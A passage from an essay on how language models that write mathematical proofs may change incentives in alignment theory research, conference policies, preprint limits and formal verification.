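The defence could become harder to apply now that AI can do much of the mathematics, and conferences have begun to adapt. COLT 2026 let authors use language models for mathematics and encouraged them to mention any imaginative proof that a model supplied, but kept them responsible for the proof's correctness. AISTATS also let authors use AI in their research and encouraged them to explain any notable uses.

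The effect of AI-generated proofs on incentives is still a matter of prediction. Reviewers of theory have often treated a difficult proof as a sign of a valuable paper, and that sign becomes less informative when a model can produce the proof. Models also make routine variations easier to produce. A theorist could have a model attempt all 64 combinations of four kinds of feedback, four penalties and four coverage conditions. Each correct theorem could become a separate paper that opens with a paragraph about aligning language models.

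A preprint server could limit how many papers each person submits, but the limit would have to be strict. At two papers a month, the theorist with 64 theorems would need 32 months to post them alone, but only eight if she and three coauthors took turns submitting.

Making proofs easier to produce could also improve the subject, because a theorist who spends less time on algebra can spend more on choosing assumptions, for example by talking to the people who manage raters. She could also ask a model to search for counterexamples to popular training methods, like the one Li and Yan found for exploration bonuses. Programs that check formal proofs should catch some errors that reviewers miss, and an attempt to formalize Gaikwad's claim about majority votes would probably have exposed the mistake. But these programs would accept a theorem about Bradley–Terry raters even if no real rater behaves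 that way, and they don't check a paper's introduction.
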